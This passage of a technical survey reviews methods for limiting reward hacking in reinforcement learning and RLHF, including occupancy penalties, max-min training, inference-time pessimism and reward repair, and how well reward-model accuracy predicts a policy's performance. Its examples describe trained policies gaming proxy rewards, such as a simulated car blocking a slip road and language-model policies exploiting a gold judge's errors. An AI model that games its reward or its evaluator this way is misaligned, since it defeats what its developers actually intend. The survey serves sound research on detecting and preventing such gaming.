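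The penalty can also prevent any progress. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which no policy has a bound above 0, even though some policy beats the base policy on both rewards without trying anything new. For the same r, they construct another problem in which maximising the bound gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. We therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether the method will help.

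### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same assumption but train the policy to do well under the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. This is a max-min problem, since the policy maximises a return that an imagined adversary minimises. For a given policy, the adversary's best choice leaves an improvement of

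r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

With r = 0.9, G = 0.8 and a divergence of 1, this bound is 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the first. The improvement comes from the G² under the root. We can write the rescaled true reward as r times the rescaled proxy plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Part of the policy's divergence from the base policy produced the proxy gain, and that part can't lower the remainder.

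The adversary's reward function attains this value, so r, G and χ² alone can't guarantee a larger improvement. However, both bounds fall to 0 at the same divergence, G²/(1 − r²), which is about 3.4 in this example. The max-min bound therefore guarantees a larger improvement only in cases where the other bound already guarantees some improvement.

The table compares the bounds for the proxy that overrates c. Improvements are in standard deviations of the true reward.

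| Policy | First bound | Max-min bound | Actual improvement | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0 |
| a 97%, c 3% | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Always c | −10.1 | −6.7 | −6.7 | 1 |

Both bounds are higher for the mixture than for "always a", although "always a" is better under the true reward. Another true reward with the same correlation would make "always a" worse than the mixture, and the training algorithm has no information that distinguishes these two possible true rewards.

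Both theorems exclude policies that visit a state-action pair the base policy never visits. The correlation does not limit the true reward there, so the adversary could make it arbitrarily low. This rules out any guarantee for a policy that discovers something entirely new, however good the discovery is.

### Results in five environments

Nobody can compute the divergence exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the trained policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. If the discriminator were perfectly trained, its output for each pair would give the ratio of how often the two policies visit that pair, and the divergence can be calculated from these ratios.

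Tests of the method used five environments where training on the proxy alone fails badly. In a traffic simulator, where the proxy is average speed, a car learns to stop on the slip road so that traffic on the motorway never has to let anyone in. In a diabetes simulator, the proxy favours cheap treatment over the patient's health. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political damage from lockdowns. In a small grid world, a robot gets proxy reward for standing under a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it. The fifth environment is a chatbot trained on a small reward model and judged by a much larger one.

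The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. The KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state.

| Environment | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
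| Diabetes (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic and diabetes simulators, the occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, it achieved only 11%. A KL penalty on how often the policy visits each state did slightly better there, with a true reward of −10.24. In the tomato world, the penalised policy beat the one trained on the true reward, so the latter was not optimal. The last column is therefore only a rough guide to the best achievable return, and we can't calculate exact regrets from it.

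Liu and colleagues point out that the best penalty weight can't be chosen by true reward when the true reward is unknown. They also found that the discriminator received too little training, so the policies still visited pairs that the base policy almost never visits. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced these visits. Even then, the guarantee depends on estimated ratios, and the paper's bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples.

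The paper's max-min policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and similar true rewards. To set the correlation r, the authors tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. This procedure avoids using the true reward, but it isn't evidence that the actual correlation is that high. Underestimating r is safe because both bounds increase with r whenever the proxy gain is positive.

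A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which gives the adversary fewer options. The designer can then see from the adversary's weights which features the policy neglects. This variant had the best returns under the worst weighting of the listed features, but lost its advantage when the true reward included a feature that the designer had left out.

### When a KL penalty on actions fails

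Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained policy from the base policy instead. This is the average of log(p/q) over the trained policy's actions, where p and q are the probabilities that the trained and base policies give to each action. It is easy to compute from these probabilities, but in a long task, small changes in them can add up to a large change in which states the policy visits.

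Suppose a robot starts in a corridor, where the true reward is 1 per step. It can enter a loading bay, where the reward is 0, but it can't leave the bay afterwards. The base policy enters the bay with probability 0.01 per step, and the trained policy with probability 0.02. With γ = 0.99, training raises the robot's discounted share of time in the bay from 50% to 66%, and its normalised regret from 0.50 to 0.67. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over the trained policy's discounted time, is only 0.0013, while the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures is 0.11.

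As γ approaches 1 and both probabilities shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, the increase in regret stays about the same while the KL divergence tends to 0. So no fixed penalty weight is large enough for every environment. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for a broad family of penalties on actions, including chi-squared ones, and for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1. Their construction adds states where the proxy and the true reward agree, which makes the overall correlation positive even though the proxy is wrong about the equivalent of the loading bay.

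For chatbots, the divergence between action distributions usually equals the divergence between occupancy measures. This is true if a whole response counts as one action. For KL divergence, it is also true if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. It fails when users reply or tools return unpredictable results, because the model's choices then affect which situations it faces later.

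### When reward errors have heavy tails

Even for single responses, a KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting rare, very large errors in the proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

For example, suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but errors in the proxy give a response from the base policy a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³. The table shows two policies that behave like the base policy, except that they give responses with very high proxy rewards slightly more often.

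| Responses made more likely | New probability | Increase in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward above 1,000 | 0.01 | about 15 | 0.15 | about 100,000 |
| Proxy reward above 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | about 15 | 0.0003 | about 100,000,000 |

The second policy has a large proxy gain and almost no KL divergence from the base policy, but its average true reward differs from the base policy's by at most 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy has a heavy tail, then for any desired proxy reward, some policy achieves it with a KL divergence as small as we like. They do not prove that training finds such policies.

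In this example, the chi-squared penalty prevents the exploit because it squares the ratio between the new and old probabilities. With a tail of 1/t^1.5, however, the chi-squared divergence would also tend to 0. The proxy's variance would then be infinite, so the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem relies on would be undefined.

If the proxy reward has a light-tailed distribution, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in its mean. For a normally distributed proxy reward, raising the mean by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 50. This limits how far optimisation can raise the proxy reward, but it doesn't ensure that the true reward rises. To guarantee that, Kwa and colleagues also assume that the proxy's error is independent of the true reward.

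Independence helps because the best policy under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies each response's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(proxy reward/β). If the proxy is the true reward plus an error, this factor is the product of one exponential for the true reward and one for the error. When the error is independent of the true reward, its exponential does not affect the distribution of true rewards, so lowering β keeps shifting probability towards responses with higher true rewards. If true rewards have an upper limit, the average approaches it and the regret tends to 0.

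Selecting for higher proxy scores may stop raising the true reward at some point, even if the proxy's errors average zero at every level of true reward. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for responses with a true reward above 1 or below −1, and has random errors with standard deviation 2 for those in between. Extremely high proxy scores come almost entirely from the middle group, so selecting for them can't raise the average true reward above about 1. If the errors had standard deviation 2 for every response and were independent of the true reward, the average would grow without limit as selection became stricter.

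To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 chatbot responses scores that were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. This suggests light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Other researchers have nevertheless seen true performance fall when language models optimise learned rewards, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward.

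A cap on the proxy reward removes the heavy tail, but it may introduce a new error. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

### Pessimism when choosing a response

Best-of-N sampling gets worse with too many samples if the proxy overrates rare responses. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that applies a chi-squared penalty without retraining the model. Each response's probability becomes its base probability multiplied by

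max(0, (proxy reward − λ)/β)

The designer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response scoring below λ is never chosen. Above λ, the multiplier grows only linearly with the score, so a rare response stays fairly rare even if its score is very high.

The algorithm first draws N responses from the base policy and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through N responses one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more response from the base policy.

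For the proxy that overrates c, a suitable β is 0.077, which gives a λ of 0.85. The algorithm then rejects every b, accepts 60% of the a's and accepts every c. Because c is rare, it still returns a 97% of the time, and its normalised regret is 0.03. More samples only bring it closer to these proportions, whereas best-of-N with 500 samples returns c 99% of the time. The choice of β is important, because with β = 0.001 this algorithm would also always return c.

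Leaving out constants, the regret relative to a comparator policy with coverage coefficient C is at most about

√(C · MSE) + β · C + MSE/β

where MSE is the proxy's mean squared error on the base policy's responses. The bound holds for every sufficiently large N. The second term is the cost of too much caution and the third is the cost of too little. Setting β to √(MSE/C) makes all three terms equal, so the regret is within a constant factor of the lowest that any algorithm can guarantee.

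Choosing β this way requires knowing C and the MSE, but a moderate error has little effect on the bound. If β is three times too large or too small, the last two terms add up to 3.3 √(C · MSE) instead of 2 √(C · MSE). With rewards between 0 and 1, C = 10 and an MSE of 0.0001, the algorithm needs roughly 300 samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A KL penalty applied in the same way can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β, and Huang and colleagues note that this penalty can miss the optimal guarantee whatever its weight.

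They also tested this method in their experiments with Phi-3-Mini and N = 8,192, using the best of several values of β. They used GSM8K, a harder set of maths problems called MATH, and the maths and chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, with the pessimistic method first and best-of-N second.

| Test | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
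|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in 8 of the 12 cases, though many of the differences are within the margin of error, as expected on tests with right-or-wrong answers.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this kind of pessimism too conservative because it holds back all unusual responses, including good ones. They instead lower each response's score according to how unfamiliar the response is to the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then use its prediction error on a new response as the penalty.

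With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike the network's training data, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% without the penalty and 11.0% with it. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response gave 22.1%, so on that test the method helped by reducing the influence of a harmful reward model. Yu and colleagues' proof that their method beats best-of-N covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards and several further conditions.

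### Collecting feedback as the policy changes

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that, unlike those so far, corrects the proxy. It trains a policy on the proxy, and people compare that policy's runs with those of a reference policy, which plays the role of the base policy. The method learns a correction from these comparisons, adds it to the proxy, trains a new policy and repeats. It is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where the proxy already agrees with people's choices. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the rejected run's reward over raising the preferred run's, since reward hacking usually exploits rewards that are too high.

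One version of the method has a bound on cumulative regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the bound on the average regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. This version keeps a list of policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far. If comparing the current policy with the reference policy would reveal too little, it compares the two listed policies whose difference is most uncertain.

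The proof assumes that a run's return is a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights have known size limits, and that people's choices follow the standard formula for noisy preferences. The constants can be huge. One of them reflects how little people's answers reveal when one run is much better than the other, because people then almost always choose the better run. If the limits allow a weighted sum of 10, this constant is about 22,000.

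The researchers tested a simpler version, which always compares the current policy with the reference policy. The square-root bound doesn't cover this version, but they prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. At that point the policy is optimal for a reward that agrees with every comparison between its own runs and the reference policy's, so those comparisons can't have favoured the reference policy. The theorem assumes that the answers are error-free and reflect the regret of each run, and that the comparisons cover all the runs the two policies can produce. The simulated people in the experiments made random errors, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those experiments.

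The experiments used the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato environments. The method matched or beat every alternative in all four, including training with a divergence penalty and learning a reward from scratch, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. In the diabetes simulator, however, training much longer on the repaired reward made the policy worse.

### What the designer must know in advance

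| Method | What the designer must know | What the theory then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | A lower limit on the correlation under the base policy | A minimum improvement over the base policy, if the bound is above 0 |
| Max-min training | The same | A larger minimum improvement |
| KL penalty | That errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward | Rising true reward as the penalty weakens |
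| Inference-time pessimism | The mean squared error and the comparator's coverage | Near-optimal regret relative to the comparator |
| Repair with extra exploration | The relevant features, and how people's answers depend on them | Average regret that shrinks with 1/√T |
| Repair as tested | That answers are error-free and reflect regret | A final policy at least as good as the reference policy |

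Early stopping requires similar knowledge, in the form of a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

People can estimate the correlation and the mean squared error by rating a sample of the base policy's behaviour, but the sample may miss the errors that matter most. In the three-action example, 100 random choices by the base policy do not include c 37% of the time. Because the proxy is exact for a and b, the measured correlation in those samples is 1 and the measured error is 0. A penalty would then seem unnecessary, but training without one leads to "always c".

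Reward repair would reveal this mistake after the first round of training. The trained policy would always choose c, the reference policy would nearly always choose a or b, and people comparing the two would usually prefer the reference policy. People can give this feedback only after a policy has made the bad choice, so the method is much safer in a simulator than with a real robot.

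## How well does a reward model's accuracy predict the policy's true performance?

A reward model's accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which it gives the better response the higher score. Accuracy predicts a policy's true performance fairly well if the reward model only picks among finished responses, but often poorly if the policy trains on the scores. Developers rely on accuracy because measuring it takes only a fixed set of labelled responses. The direct test is to train a language model on each candidate reward model and evaluate the trained models, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes this as far too expensive for routine use.

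### Standing in for the true reward

In most experiments with chatbots, a second reward model, called the gold model, stands in for the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses, researchers train a proxy reward model on those labels and optimise a policy against the proxy, and the gold model then scores the policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to imitate the way real human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. For example, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 70 million and 160 million.

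Other experiments use tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, or ask people to judge the policy's outputs. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment that trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B with nine reward models and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Few studies collect human votes. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a policy throughout training.

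Even with a gold model, researchers seldom report normalised regret. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it using the best and worst policies within a given KL divergence of the base policy, but nobody knows how to find those policies for a language model. They therefore compute

(J(π) − J(base)) / (J(gold-trained) − J(base))

where the gold-trained policy comes from the same training procedure with the gold model as the reward. A value of 1 means that training on the proxy worked as well as training on the gold model, and 0 means that it achieved nothing.

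This ratio can differ greatly from normalised regret. In the three-action example, the earlier base policy, which seldom chooses c, has a return of 8.91. If gold training produces "always a", with a return of 10, then "always b" has a ratio of −0.83 but a normalised regret of only 0.2. The ratio can also exceed 1, because training on the gold model may not produce the best policy.

### Overoptimisation and relearning failures

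*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the gold-model design. As optimisation moved the policy away from the base policy, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, the whole improvement is gone.

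Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they also found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but with diminishing gains.

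*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) examines a different failure. Researchers often train a reward model and a policy together, then judge the reward model by how well that policy performs. McKinney and colleagues instead used the finished reward model to train a new policy from scratch, in small tabular environments and simulated control tasks. They found that the new policy could perform poorly, which they call a relearning failure. The severity depended on the reward model's design and on which runs were in its training data. Poor coverage in that data is a plausible cause, since a new policy may visit states that the original policy had stopped visiting.

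Researchers have since studied which measurable properties of a reward model predict the policy it will produce. For example, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) challenges the belief that a stronger reward model always gives a better language model.

### How strong is the correlation?

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each model can serve as the gold model for the other nine, which gives 90 pairs. They optimised a policy for each reward model, both with best-of-N sampling and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The prompts came from RewardBench, a test of reward models.

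Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model usually has to find the one correct response among four. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B, a small language model, on seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge.

Two studies looked only at reinforcement learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and scored the trained language models with a gold model. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

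| Study | Optimisation | Correlation between accuracy and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-N | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 0.64 |
| *R-Align* | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

A correlation of 0.87 means that accuracy accounts for about 76% of the variation in performance, and a correlation of 0.64 means about 41%. The correlation also depends on which reward models a study includes. A wide mix of good and bad models makes a high correlation easier to obtain. On one benchmark in *R-Align*, all the accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, so differences in accuracy could hardly have explained much.

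Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models, and here performance levelled off. The policy's average test score was 54.1 before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about 60 if they suited the policy. But the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, so these results would not show a decline later in training.

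### What strengthens or weakens the link

Some highly ranked reward models did badly in the same PPO experiments. Performance dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, or if its training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the reward model itself.

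The choice of test prompts also affects how well accuracy predicts performance. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, rewriting the prompts in the accuracy test weakened the correlation between accuracy and PPO performance. Accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with maths performance under best-of-N, but 0.15 under PPO.

The choice of test responses also affects how well accuracy predicts the policy's performance. For best-of-N, the most informative tests were those in which reward models had to distinguish middling responses from poor ones. For PPO, they were those that required distinguishing excellent responses from middling ones, presumably because PPO moves the policy further towards responses that the gold model ranks highly. Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64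 to 0.67 for PPO.

A benchmark that matches the task can predict a policy's performance much better than a general one. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that trained policies on multilingual prompts with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) and, for maths, *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* report similar advantages. In each case, the benchmark's creators also chose the comparison, so the results may somewhat overstate the advantage. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, warn against designing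 a benchmark only to predict overoptimisation.

*R-Align* reports the largest improvement. When the score also accounted for whether the reward model's reasons were sound, its correlation with policy performance on one benchmark rose from 0.37 to 0.95.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to different regret

Accuracy counts mistakes but doesn't record how large they are or which responses they affect. Wen and colleagues calculate what it would imply in a simple case, where the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise and both have normal distributions. Let s be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true reward. Their formula then simplifies to

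accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

Choosing responses whose proxy score is x above the average raises the true reward by s · x on average, where s is the fraction of the proxy gain that carries over to the true reward. At an accuracy of 75%, s is 0.5, and at 90% it is about 0.9.

In this case, stricter selection never lowers the true reward. In the experiments it sometimes did, so the errors were not just independent noise. With one of the ten reward models as gold, the gold score hardly fell as N grew, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Some proxies with similar accuracy also had very different curves.

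### When an accurate reward model trains slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor choice for a short training run. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores for the policy's own responses.

In the simplest kind of policy, each response has a weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight. Policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, change each weight at a rate of

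probability × (score − average score)

If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every weight changes slowly, even if the scores are in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 divided by the cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times as large.

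The researchers tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a gold model as the true reward. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth ranked responses the same way as the gold model but gave them scores that were closer together. The researchers put all scores on a common scale before comparing variances. The table shows three of the five mixtures.

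| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned only from the dataset | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

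After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but slow. Still, training on the squeezed scores clearly raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. At first, even training on the gold model raised it more slowly than training on one of the proxies.

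This shortfall comes from unfinished training, not from a wrong reward. The squeezed scores have the same best response as the gold model, so enough training without a KL penalty would remove the regret. With the learned proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall with longer training.

Longer runs help tell the two causes apart. If the proxy score and the true reward are both still rising, training is unfinished, but if the proxy score rises while the true reward falls, the proxy is wrong.

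Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so low reward variance doesn't harm it. This may be one reason accuracy predicts its results better. Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models.

Ties between scores have a similar effect. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. With the stronger of two judges, scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 gave better policies than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, though many of the differences were small. Yet this judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts. The training method learns only from differences in score between responses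 to the same prompt, and the ratings produced fewer ties.

### Errors that speed up training

Shang and colleagues show that some errors in a reward model can even help. Suppose a policy in the three-action example starts by choosing a 1% of the time, b 30% and c 69%. Its average true reward is 0.25. If it trains on the true reward, the weight of b at first grows 22 times as fast as that of a, because b is much more common. The policy shifts towards b, the probability of a falls below 1%, and normalised regret stays near 0.2 for a long time. If a proxy wrongly gives b a reward of 0, only a scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards a. Shang and colleagues prove that this advantage can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

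In one experiment, a small language model was trained to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both instructions could teach it both.

Other errors make little difference. For example, if a response's score is wrong but still below the policy's average, training makes that response less likely anyway. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a version of accuracy that ignores many such errors. It usually predicted performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with performance was still below 0.4.

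### Random and systematic errors in checkable tasks

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. Suppose a checker approves wrong answers with probability f and rejects right ones with probability g, whatever else the answers contain. If the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average verdict is

f + (1 − f − g) × true reward

This is only a shift and a rescaling, so it changes no policy's normalised regret as long as f + g is below 1. But it weakens the training signal by the factor 1 − f − g (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026).

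Experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) are consistent with this. With both of the verifier's error rates at 5%, the policy's best average score on unit tests, which check whether a program works, was 0.892. The score fell to 0.869 at 30% and to 0.781 at 50%, where the verdicts contain no information about correctness. Nearly all of these runs used a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

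Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* notes that if a checker always approves wrong answers with a certain feature, a policy can learn to produce that feature. An overall error rate doesn't distinguish this flaw from random noise.

### Typical cases and worst cases

The worst-case theorems allow a reward model with a tiny average error to produce a policy with a normalised regret of 1. Experiments suggest this is not typical. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, most of the reward models that suited the policy improved it. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, more accurate reward models usually led to at least somewhat better policies. But many experiments use short runs, KL penalties or the best checkpoint, all of which limit the harm from reward model errors. Wen and colleagues also flipped labels at random, which may produce milder errors than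 a systematic bias in human judgements would.

A correlation between accuracy and regret across reward models doesn't bound the regret of any one policy. Accuracy could perfectly predict which policy in a study had the lowest regret even if every policy's regret were large. Such a correlation is therefore more useful for choosing between reward models than for deciding whether the chosen one is safe to optimise.

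### When the gold model misleads

A gold model is itself a learned reward model, so a policy can exploit its errors. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a much larger gold judge that reasons before scoring. On a fixed test, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge about as well as those that didn't. Policies trained on the non-reasoning judges showed the usual overoptimisation, while policies trained on the reasoning judges earned very high gold scores by learning to write responses that exploited the gold judge's errors. The same strategy worked on a different judge in a popular benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much stronger model.

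Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the opposite about reasoning. Their gold judge compared short stories without reasoning. Smaller judges that reasoned agreed with it more often on a fixed test, but in seven of eight matched settings the non-reasoning judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings. Across all eight, those policies led by an average of 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. In a separate test of one reasoning judge at different training stages, the version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the version with 82.3%.

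In both studies, the judges that did better in training worked the same way as the gold judge. Some of their advantage may therefore come from sharing its preferences, a possibility Raychev and colleagues raise about their own results. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so neither study isolates the effect of reasoning.

Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of unseen pairs of human-written stories, but that figure doesn't measure how well it judges stories from an optimised policy. In a sample from one policy that the gold judge rated highly, 94% of the stories began with the same line. When a different language model compared stories from policies trained with reasoning and non-reasoning judges, it preferred the non-reasoning group's stories in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show which training produced better stories.

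If the proxy and the gold model share an error, the experiment can't detect the regret that error causes. Shared errors are most likely when both models come from the same family of language models, as they did in Raychev and colleagues' experiments. Human votes on the final policies would reveal some of these errors, unless the responses also mislead people.
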